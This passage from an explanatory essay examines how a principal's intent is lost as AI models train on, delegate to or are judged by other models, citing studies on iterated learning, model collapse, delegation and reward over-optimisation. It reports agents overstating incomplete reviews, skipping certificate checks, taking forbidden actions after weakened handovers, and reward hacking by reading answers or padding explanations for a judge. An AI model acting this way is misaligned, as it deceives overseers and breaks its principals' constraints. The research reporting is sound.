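3. It generates data from that hypothesis for the next learner.

The theorem says that the hypotheses the learners pick converge to the prior, whatever the first learner saw. The prior reproduces itself: if one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, its data follow p(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

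Σ p(d) × p(h|d) = p(h),

summed over all possible data. Any other starting distribution drifts towards the prior, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

Suppose the engineer wants exports judged by whether customers see a change, but models assume by default that exports should be judged by whether they pass the tests, and give the engineer's standard a prior probability of 10%. Each model sees one example from its predecessor, and an example points to the standard behind it 90% of the time.

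If the example points to the customers' standard, the odds of that standard against the tests are

(0.9 × 0.1) : (0.1 × 0.9) = 1 : 1,

so the model picks it half of the time. If the example points to the tests, the odds are 1 to 81, and the model picks the customers' standard about 1% of the time. A model taught by someone with the customers' standard therefore adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 45%. A model whose teacher has the tests' standard adopts the customers' standard 6% of the time.

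| Generations after the engineer | Customers' standard, one example each | Customers' standard, five examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 2 | 24% | 90% |
| 5 | 11% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 61% |
| 50 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |

More examples slow the decline but don't change where it ends. According to the Telephone Theorem, a long chain keeps only the information that its steps conserve. In iterated learning, the learners' default replaces the rest.

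If the models had given the customers' standard a prior of 90%, the chain would have ended at 90%, and the engineer might have concluded that the request had reached the last model. But the last model would have picked that standard just as often if the engineer had asked for the opposite, so the mutual information between the request and the result is still zero. A good default makes this loss harmless for people who want the default, but people who want something else usually get the default too.

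### How much teaching keeps a message alive

*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) illustrates the theorem with Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages. If a Quenya speaker teaches Quenya to an English speaker, who teaches it to another, and so on, what they teach eventually becomes plain English. The paper also describes an experiment in which people saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine rounds, the points followed a rising line.

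The theorem assumes that every learner receives the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang prove that a chain can keep its original hypothesis forever, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of examples grows slowly. The t-th learner needs

(4/d²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p₁))

examples, where n is the number of hypotheses, p₁ is the prior probability of the original one, and d measures how different its examples look from those of its closest rival.

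In the export case, d² is 0.64. For the first generation, 38 examples are enough to keep the customers' standard with 95% probability, rising to 52 for the tenth and 67 for the hundredth. The number of examples grows logarithmically, the same growth that lets relays carry a message down a chain of any length.

Preserving an unusual wish doesn't take many more examples, since lowering its prior from 10% to 0.1% adds about 29 per generation. Wishes that rarely make a visible difference are much harder to preserve. If no example shows a customer using the missing column, d is zero, and no number of examples can preserve the engineer's condition.

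### Where language models depart from the theorem

To test the theorem, Zhu and Griffiths ran GPT-4 in chains, with each answer used to produce the next prompt. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a man's lifespan from his current age, and a program then picked a random age below that prediction for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. The answers settled after about two steps for lifespans and 11 for film earnings, and they resembled what people assume in similar experiments.

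In the coin-flipping task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and the program used that prediction to set the coin's bias for the next ten flips. Strangely, most chains ended with predictions of nearly all heads or nearly all tails, as if GPT-4 assumed that most coins are completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. A model that has no assumptions and repeats the proportion it saw would produce the same pattern. After seeing three heads in ten flips, it predicts 30 in 100. The next ten flips might contain two heads or five, and the count drifts until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. The chance of ending at all heads equals the starting proportion, so the end state is a "false prior" that depends on the starting data and doesn't reveal any assumption in the model.

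GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like this. Two Claude models from 2024 settled around half heads wherever they started, as the theorem predicts. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains ended at all heads. On lifespans, every model that Cui and Yu tested converged to similar answers from different starting points.

A chain of models that each copy the previous one faithfully can thus keep some information forever. If the first proportion is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the final state still carries 0.12 bits of information about which it was. But the proportion eventually ends at 0% or 100%, so a principal who wants a model to ask for confirmation in three cases out of ten would end up with one that always asks or never does.

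### Model collapse

In these tests the models' weights stayed fixed, but training a new model on an old one's outputs can cause a further problem called *model collapse*. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models repeatedly trained on generated data lose the rare parts of the original data.

Sampling alone can eliminate a rare instruction. Suppose one request in a thousand forbids any contact with customer records, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the previous model and reproduces their proportions exactly. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 examples contain no such prohibition, in which case the model trained on them would not generate one. The chance that the prohibition has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

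Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse can be prevented by adding generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the original data gives every generation information about the source that hasn't passed through earlier models. For intent, the equivalent would be to keep the principal's own messages and judgements in every training set.

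By 2026, researchers were mainly asking when model collapse happens rather than whether it does. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reviews studies that found mixtures of real and generated data to be stable. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also cites work in which a small share of generated data did serious harm, and mentions a count of eight definitions of collapse. Zhang and colleagues prove that two models training on each other's outputs settle into a single stable state if each round contains enough real data. The gap between their alignment scores and those of models trained only on real data is then at most proportional to the share of generated data. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

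Guo and colleagues studied what disappears first. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, each time using 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Every generation started from the same base model, so every learner had the same default, as in the theorem.

The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context and on what the speaker means, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones. Irregular verbs became regular, with "wrung" turning into "wringed" by the third generation.

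Guo and colleagues also scored how systematically sentence forms matched their meanings, and filtered some of the chains.

| Training data | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Natural text, best 70% of passages kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The unfiltered chains started differently but ended in nearly the same place, which fits the theorem. Both also improved at first, so a developer who stopped checking after three generations would have concluded that the training was helping. Keeping a random 70% of passages made no difference. The filter that worked used a larger model to check whether each passage was consistent, could be used to answer questions and survived summarising. This brought in judgements from outside the chain, but a model trained to score well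 on these checks might learn to exploit them.

The experiment used small, old models and measured language, not intent. Guo and colleagues say nobody knows when fine-tuning resembles a Bayesian learner's choice closely enough for the theorem to apply. Still, the order in which things were lost is worrying, because a principal's unusual conditions are likely to be rare and dependent on context.

### Values that travel in unrelated data

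A student model can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer survey questions the way one of two groups does, such as Democrats or Republicans. These copies answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers, with no opinion questions.

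Liu and colleagues compared students of teachers with opposite leanings, so any leaning the students already had would cancel out. The students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every type of student, task and group, even on opinion questions that the teachers' own training had not covered. Two of the three students came from different model families than the teacher, though transfer was weakest for one of these, Qwen3 1.7B.

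Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a more extreme case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a teacher model told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on these numbers sometimes says its favourite animal is the cat. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in some open models. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when teacher and student had different base models, so the transfer across model families in Liu and colleagues' study goes further.

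*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, training the whole model might not pass on such traits in this way. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their work with full training, but that part measured how strongly models absorb opinions from training data, not whether students inherit them.

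In both studies, the training data carried information about the teacher that a person reading it would probably miss. Checking the data for unwanted opinions therefore can't guarantee that none get through. A teacher could also pass on good values this way, but the student picks up the teacher's disposition, which helps the principal only to the extent that the teacher already has the principal's values.

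Training can also exaggerate patterns in the data. When most of Liu and colleagues' opinion data came from one group, the models' answers matched that group's views even more often than the data did. They tested single steps of training, but if the same thing happened at every generation, a modest majority view could become the only one the models express.

Later correction didn't always remove an acquired preference. With balanced data, a second round of ordinary fine-tuning restored neutrality, but DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left models close to where they started. Some reversals were also shallow. When Liu and colleagues weakened the effect of the last training stage, models that had switched sides since their first stage reverted on an average of 21% to 59% of the relevant answers, depending on the direction of the switch and the number of stages.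 For models whose final leaning matched their first-stage leaning, the average was at most 6%.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions can pass on flaws more directly. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent improved another agent's instructions. Some tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, so the first agent added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean set of tasks.

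### People choosing what the next model learns

People can restore information about their wishes to a chain of models by choosing which outputs the next model trains on. But repeated selection turns mild preferences into absolute ones. Suppose a model produces two kinds of answer equally often, and people comparing one of each prefer the first kind 73% of the time. If each new model reproduces the proportions of the chosen answers, the first kind makes up 62% of outputs after one round, 93% after five and over 99% after ten.

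Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a loop in which the model's owner chooses which outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep.

| The two sides' favourite outputs | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| The same | Only the shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the overlap |
| Completely different | The owner's favourites, narrowed to those the public likes best |

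They also prove an impossibility theorem. If the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- outputs that only one side likes best keep a lasting share, for both sides
- swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged
- the outcome doesn't depend on what the model produced at the start

Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. But their results in the table show that the first property is impossible whenever the favourites differ, even if designers give up the other two. Preserving minority wishes would require a different mechanism, such as reserving part of the training data for them.

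The owner's advantage also seems to depend on details of the setup. When people choose from large pools, each side's selection multiplies an output's odds by a factor that depends on that side's reward for it, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If both selections fed back equally, the output with the highest combined reward should win. The experiments, which used simple simulations and GPT-2 models that learned to write sentences of a preferred length, are too small to settle this.

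Training a model on more human-selected data can make it worse at producing what its users want. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators partly on each other's outputs. A colour score simulated human preferences, favouring warm images from one model and cool images from the other. Adding selected images to the warm model's training data raised its score when the cool model supplied at most 30% of its generated training data, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger.

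This can also happen without conflicting preferences. Suppose selection makes images one unit warmer but also one unit darker, and the other model responds to each unit of darkness by making its images 1.5 units cooler. If those images return to the first model, the net effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so selecting for warmth makes the images cooler. Zhang and colleagues' worked example has the same net effect, but repeated training would move its two models away from the balance point. Their image experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem can occur in practice.

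People's wishes may also change in response to the models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who gradually come to prefer whatever the model shows them. When users started out preferring aeroplanes and the model trained only on images they selected, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. By then the model's output matches its users' preferences, but that match is little evidence of what they would have wanted without the model.

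When 90% of the training data were real images, the mix stayed nearly even from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to a single outcome, but at this experiment's settings, the proof applies only when generated data makes up less than about one part in ten billion. The experiment suggests that far less real data may be enough. It provides less evidence about changing preferences, because the users' tastes shifted only 1% of the way per round, and varying that rate mainly affected the speed.

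The choice of real data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of image to keep at least 8% of the output. They achieved this when a third of the training data was a mix of real images chosen to protect those four kinds, but not when half of it was an even mix of real images. Developers who want to preserve rare prohibitions could similarly use their limited supply of human judgements on the cases most likely to disappear.

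### Measuring drift from the first model

Checking each model only against its predecessor can miss a gradual loss. In the export chain with five examples per generation, the probability that a model holds the customers' standard never drops by more than 5 percentage points from one generation to the next, but it drops by 34 points between the first model and the tenth.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures drift from the first version of a system. Its index combines changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary of answers, with the most weight on meaning. The improvement process stops if the index rises above 0.44 or if an answer violates all of its explicit constraints.

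The test used Qwen3 8B on 189 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of improvement each. Scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, with no constraint violations and average drift of about 0.33. On truthfulness questions, scores rose by only 3.8%, and there were 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

This is weak evidence that the safeguards preserved the model's goals. The improvement came from new prompts, and the study did not run the same process without safeguards for comparison. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many tasks converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The index measures how much answers have changed, so a better solution with a different structure counts as drift, and a small edit that removes one important condition may barely change the index.

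Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods measure gains in ability more directly than they measure whether constraints survive or people can still intervene. SAHOO tracks constraints alongside ability, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a fault present from the start. If the first model in the export job already evaluates code only by whether it passes the tests, its successors could show no drift and still drop the customer's column.

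## What is lost when AI agents hand tasks to other agents?

Agents also pass intent to one another without retraining, through messages, summaries and shared files. Some agents delegate without prompting. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), users asked for reviews of large collections of files and neither required nor prohibited sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 never did. When Sonnet 5 and Fable left a review incomplete, they overstated the work in 56% of cases that used sub-agents and 74% of cases that did not. The agents chose when to delegate, so delegation may not explain the difference.

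Experiments on chains of AI agents measure whether facts, wording, documents or correct answers survive. These are only partial proxies for what a principal wants.

### Repeating a message

In the simplest chains, models only pass on a text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news story began by reporting that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined instead. After 100, a small car had received compensation for an accident and an explosion.

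Another model split each version into individual facts and checked them against the original. On news stories, accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. In a chain with two models and four intermediate languages, only about 5% of the facts still matched after ten rounds, or 50 translations.

Much of this loss came from randomness in the models' choice of words. With almost no randomness, accuracy on French round trips fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The Telephone Theorem would predict this, because once a text comes back unchanged, a model without randomness will return it unchanged every time. A stricter prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing details also reduced the loss.

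Instructions to be accurate can make a chain look more reliable than it would otherwise be. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated an experiment in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. The original prompt told them to do this "as accurately as possible". When that phrase was removed, the message's meaning drifted significantly faster. Drift did not differ significantly between agents without the phrase and agents told to be inaccurate, but the estimated gap was larger than the one from removing the phrase, though less certain. Agents at work usually have to write a plan or a summary, so results from chains whose only goal is accurate copying may be too optimistic for them.

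Repeated rewriting can also change a text's tone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, the researchers fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value.

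If s is 0.2, two texts that start 10 points apart end up 2 points apart on average. The researchers call the value texts converge towards an *attractor*, and 1 − s its strength. Attractors were strongest when the task was to continue a text and weakest when it was to rephrase one. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a value close to zero. A principal who wants an angry letter might therefore get a polite one if enough agents rework it.

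Stronger models can largely avoid losing facts. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) asked models to re-encode a message faithfully at each step and found no telephone effect with strong models, but a large one with a weak model. Even the weak model usually preserved mistakes. When the researchers put a wrong value into the message at the third step, it remained at the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message's format. An agent that sees only the message may have no way to tell that a value is wrong.

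### Editing the same document many times

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested whether documents keep their content when a model edits them repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields. Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. The model worked through 20 steps, each in a new session, and a program scored how much of the original content remained.

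| Model | After 2 steps | After 20 steps | If the loss continued at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

These were the best of 19 models, and they lost 25% of the content on average. GPT-4o, which was 16 months older than GPT-5.4, lost 85.3%. The best models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

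The last column applies the survival formula, (1 − ε)ᵏ, to the loss in the first two steps. The real losses were smaller, probably because they were uneven. About 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lost at least 10 points, and 62% of Gemini's runs had no such failure. If some documents are much easier to damage than others, most early losses fall on those, and the average then declines more slowly. Short tests can also mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps (91.5% and 91.1%) but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

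Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly altered it. The errors that remain in better models' work may therefore be harder to notice, since a wrong amount in a ledger may stand out less than a missing section.

Python files were an exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept them practically intact, with scores of at least 98%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues found that models did better on structured and repetitive documents. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models do best in areas, such as code, where their answers can be checked automatically during training.

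Redundancy may help too. If a model changes a function's name in one place, the calls to that function still contain the old name, which can reveal the mistake. If it changes 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 800, the rest of the text may not reveal the mistake. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Several conditions made the losses worse. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but only 59.9% of those with about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from its context raised its overall score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving four GPT models tools for reading files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points, although the tools were basic and the models still often wrote out whole files.

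The benchmark measures whether content stays intact when every instruction is complete and reversible. In the export job, the engineer wanted the code to change, so comparing the new file with the old one could not show whether the new one was right. Python code staying intact in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that delegation preserves the purpose of a programming request.

### Details added on the way down

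*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied a single handover. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked up simple facts such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, the model searched the web itself. In others, an *orchestrator*, the agent that divides up the work, could reach the web only through sub-agents, which were copies of the same model that returned only their final answers.

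| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts too recent for the model to know |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| Model searches by itself | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Requiring the orchestrator to delegate did not lower the average score when the facts could already be in its training data, but lowered it by 9 percentage points when the facts were new. The largest drop was GPT-5's on recent economic growth rates, from 89% to 35%.

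Orchestrators often added details to the question. One request mentioned *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, without saying it was a book. GPT-5 asked its sub-agent about a song of the same name, and the sub-agent correctly answered 2015. The user meant the novel, so their intent was lost even though the sub-agent did exactly what it was asked.

When GPT-5 added a statement of what kind of work a title was, it was right 76% to 93% of the time for older books but only 4% to 6% of the time for recent ones. Forbidding such additions could also do harm, since an orchestrator helped a sub-agent find the right book by adding the correct author to the title *Sebring*. An orchestrator that uses background knowledge can therefore clarify an ambiguous request or replace it with a different one, and the sub-agent can't tell which has happened.

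### Failures that never come back up

Delegation also hides problems from the agent that has to respond to them. When a website refused access to a page, models that searched by themselves still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. A model that does its own searching can see which page failed and look elsewhere, while an orchestrator sees only what the sub-agent reports.

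Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report pages they couldn't open. When delegation was compulsory, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 35% to 44%, but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 73% to 64%. The orchestrator received more information, but this didn't reliably lead to better answers.

Some losses happen in the software around the models. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how this software may shorten a tool's output before the agent reads it or drop older parts of a conversation. An important result from one agent may also never reach the agent that writes the final verdict. A more capable model won't necessarily prevent these losses, because it can't use text that the software has removed.

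### How far a mistake spreads

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, inserted faults into the first stage of arithmetic chains run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Excluding tool failures, a fault corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. An increase is expected, because each stage calculates with the previous stage's result and a wrong number will usually make every later result wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly built into the test.

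The type of fault mattered more. When a tool failed, the model always did the calculation itself and the error didn't spread. When an instruction was ambiguous, the chain reached the right answer 30% of the time. It never reached the right answer when context was corrupted or results conflicted, and retrying only repeated the mistake.

Of these, the ambiguous instructions are closest to a problem of intent, because the model has to infer which operation the sender wanted. The success rate rose from 30% to 40% when the same calculation was presented as a loan application. The business context may have made the intended operation easier to guess, but with 30 runs of each version, the difference could be chance.

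### A weak agent in a strong chain

Companies often delegate to cheaper models, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the handover or from the weaker agent. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) separated these two causes. They gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex questions to answer from files that included some misleading information. In one test of 180 questions, the agents gave the following numbers of wrong answers.

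| Who read the files | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator itself | 1 | 0 |
| A sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator | 0 | 1 |
| A weaker sub-agent | 20 | 44 |

Delegating to an equally strong sub-agent added almost no error. Delegating to a weaker one caused no errors if the files contained nothing misleading. Errors arose when a weaker model had to judge which information to trust and the orchestrator saw only its report.

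Equal strength isn't always enough. In *Lost in Delegation*, accuracy fell even though the orchestrator and sub-agents were copies of the same model. The orchestrator had less opportunity to change the question in Wang and Mannby's study, because their questions named both possible answers and the files contained everything needed to choose between them.

Reports may be safer if they preserve *provenance*, the information about where a claim came from. In a harder test, Claude Code's orchestrator noticed a reason to doubt the misleading source every time it read the files itself, but the weaker sub-agent mentioned that reason in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer after 22% of the reports that mentioned the reason and 64% of those that didn't. In the test shown above, however, the figures were 7% and 13%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and Mannby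 didn't control which reports mentioned the reason, so they can't show that mentioning it prevented errors.

### Giving later agents the original

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of access to the original problem. They tested 21 open models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on maths problems divided among three or four stages, each with a fixed prompt. Every later stage saw only the previous stage's output in one version, and also saw the original problem in the other.

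| Model, in a four-stage chain | Previous output only | With the original problem | One call, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |

Showing the original problem recovered most of the loss, but the chains still did worse than a single call to the same model. On another set of problems, adding a similar amount of text with almost all the words blanked out didn't help, so the benefit came from the content. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the loss.

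Much of the loss came from a stage that had to list only the quantities in the problem and the question. A list containing 12 and 5 doesn't show whether the next stage should add or divide them. In a three-stage chain, the loss caused by withholding the original problem fell from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0 when Gemma 3 was also told to keep "every relationship stated between" the quantities.

If only one later stage can see the original, it should be a stage after the point where information is lost. For Gemma 3, showing the original to such a stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that showing it to every stage would have recovered. On the harder problem set, all seven models tested did slightly worse when the stage just before the loss saw the original than when no later stage did. The data processing inequality helps explain why, since anything the earlier stage learns from the original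 must still pass through the step that loses information.

Returning to a full record also works for knowledge that an agent has gained during the job. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well six models could hand over rules they had worked out. All six lost some information, mostly by summarising earlier summaries, and that part of the loss disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the record instead.

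Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in every chain check its work against an independent source. The original text is enough for a maths problem, but the engineer never named the column that mattered, so the original message would not be enough here.

### When a condition becomes a suggestion

A handover can mention a principal's condition without preserving it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that summaries between agents tend to include facts but omit the restrictions on them. The next agent then treats private information as ordinary, because the summary doesn't show that it was ever restricted.

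*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring whether intent survives. In one of its tasks, an agent has to send a document to an outside company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. The first agent correctly identifies the problem. A handover then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The last agent, which sees this description but not the full policy, asks to send the document.

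The main experiment covered 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and every run began with a correct warning. The light summary and normal handover in the table come from a smaller test within the study.

| Type of handover | Condition weakened or lost | Last agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Condition passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handover | 100% | 54.2% |
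| Responsibility deferred to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compression over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The researchers designed some of the handovers to put pressure on the condition, and they simulated several compression steps within one response. They also had the last agent treat the handover as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. But the results show that an agent can know about a missing approval and fail to recognise that it must stop. A test that checked only whether the handover mentioned the approval would have missed this.

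Sun and colleagues then repaired damaged handovers by restoring four things: an explicit instruction to stop, the missing requirement, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, the instruction to stop was enough by itself, while naming the missing requirement reduced forbidden actions only from 81.2% to 73.4%.

Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But it left about 95% of the handovers as damaged as before. Anyone who looked only at the final action would have concluded that the condition had survived. An agent that later relied on the same handover without checking for authorisation could still break the rule.

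## What changes when a model is trained to satisfy its AI supervisor?

An agent that receives a garbled instruction usually acts on it, but a model in training tries many responses and shifts towards the ones its supervisor scores highly. If the supervisor overrates some bad responses, training makes them more common, and further training can make the problem worse.

### Why random noise is the mild case

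*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an AI judge's score for an answer into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in a judge's scores changes from one judgement to the next and averages out to zero. It slows training down, but over thousands of answers it doesn't favour one kind over another. Bias depends on the answer. For example, a judge may prefer answers that are long or that flatter the user. Training raises the average score, which it can do by improving the answers or by making them appeal more to the judge's biases.

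A bias in the judge that is the same for every answer does no harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that such a bias can't make quality fall while the judge's scores rise.

Even an accurate judge can approve many bad answers when a model searches for approval. Suppose 5% of an agent's candidate solutions are good, and a judge is right about 95% of candidates, whether they are good or bad. The agent submits candidates until the judge approves one. Bad candidates are so much more common that half of the approved solutions will be bad. If the judge's errors are random, having it evaluate each candidate three times and taking the majority verdict raises the share of approved solutions that are good to 88%. If the judge misreads the same candidates every time, the share stays at 50%.

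Training can make matters worse by changing which answers the model produces. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10. At the start, 75% of the model's answers are mediocre and deserve a 4, and 20% are good and deserve an 8. The judge scores both correctly. The other 5% deserve a 2 but contain a phrase that always earns a 10. Each round of training doubles an answer's relative frequency for every two points in its score.

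| Rounds of training | Good answers | Answers with the phrase | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 65% | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 9.6 | 3.2 |

The answers improve at first because good ones replace mediocre ones, but then answers that the judge overrates become the majority. In a test before training, the judge would have rated 95% of answers correctly, but after four rounds it rates only 20% of the model's answers correctly. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which answers it sees, and training changes those answers.

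The scores in this example still contain all the information about quality, because anyone who knew that a 10 meant a bad answer could correct for it. Training does harm here because it rewards high scores as if they meant good answers. Fano's inequality limits how well a learner can do with its feedback, but a model trained for high scores can do much worse than that limit.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

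Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with three models. A *gold* reward model stood in for people and supplied preferences, and a *proxy* reward model learned from those preferences. A *policy*, the model that writes the answers, then trained on the proxy's scores. The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

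Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts the gold score during reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which compares how likely the new and old policies are to give the new policy's answers. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

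With natural logarithms, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). A policy that goes about 2.7 times as far as the peak therefore loses its entire gain in gold score, whatever the values of α and β.

Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but they over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for a bias toward long answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

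Researchers can see the peak in these experiments because they have a gold score, but a company that trains a model on an AI judge's scores sees only the rising proxy curve. Knowing in advance how much training a given set of preferences can support would help, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often left this question out.

Agents that revise their own instructions to satisfy a judge can have the same problem. In some runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the agent found a way to access the answers instead of doing the task. The reported score for these runs was 100% across all six sets of tests, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs. In another case, an agent learned to fill its explanations with terms the judge rewarded, which raised its score without improving the explanations.

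### A student that follows its teacher too well

A model can be good at a task but bad at judging another model's attempts at it. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They treated the teacher's likelihood for each of the student's words as a reward, and compared a training run that worked with one that collapsed, testing both on problems from a mathematics competition.

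| Run | Model | Correct | Hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful | Student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
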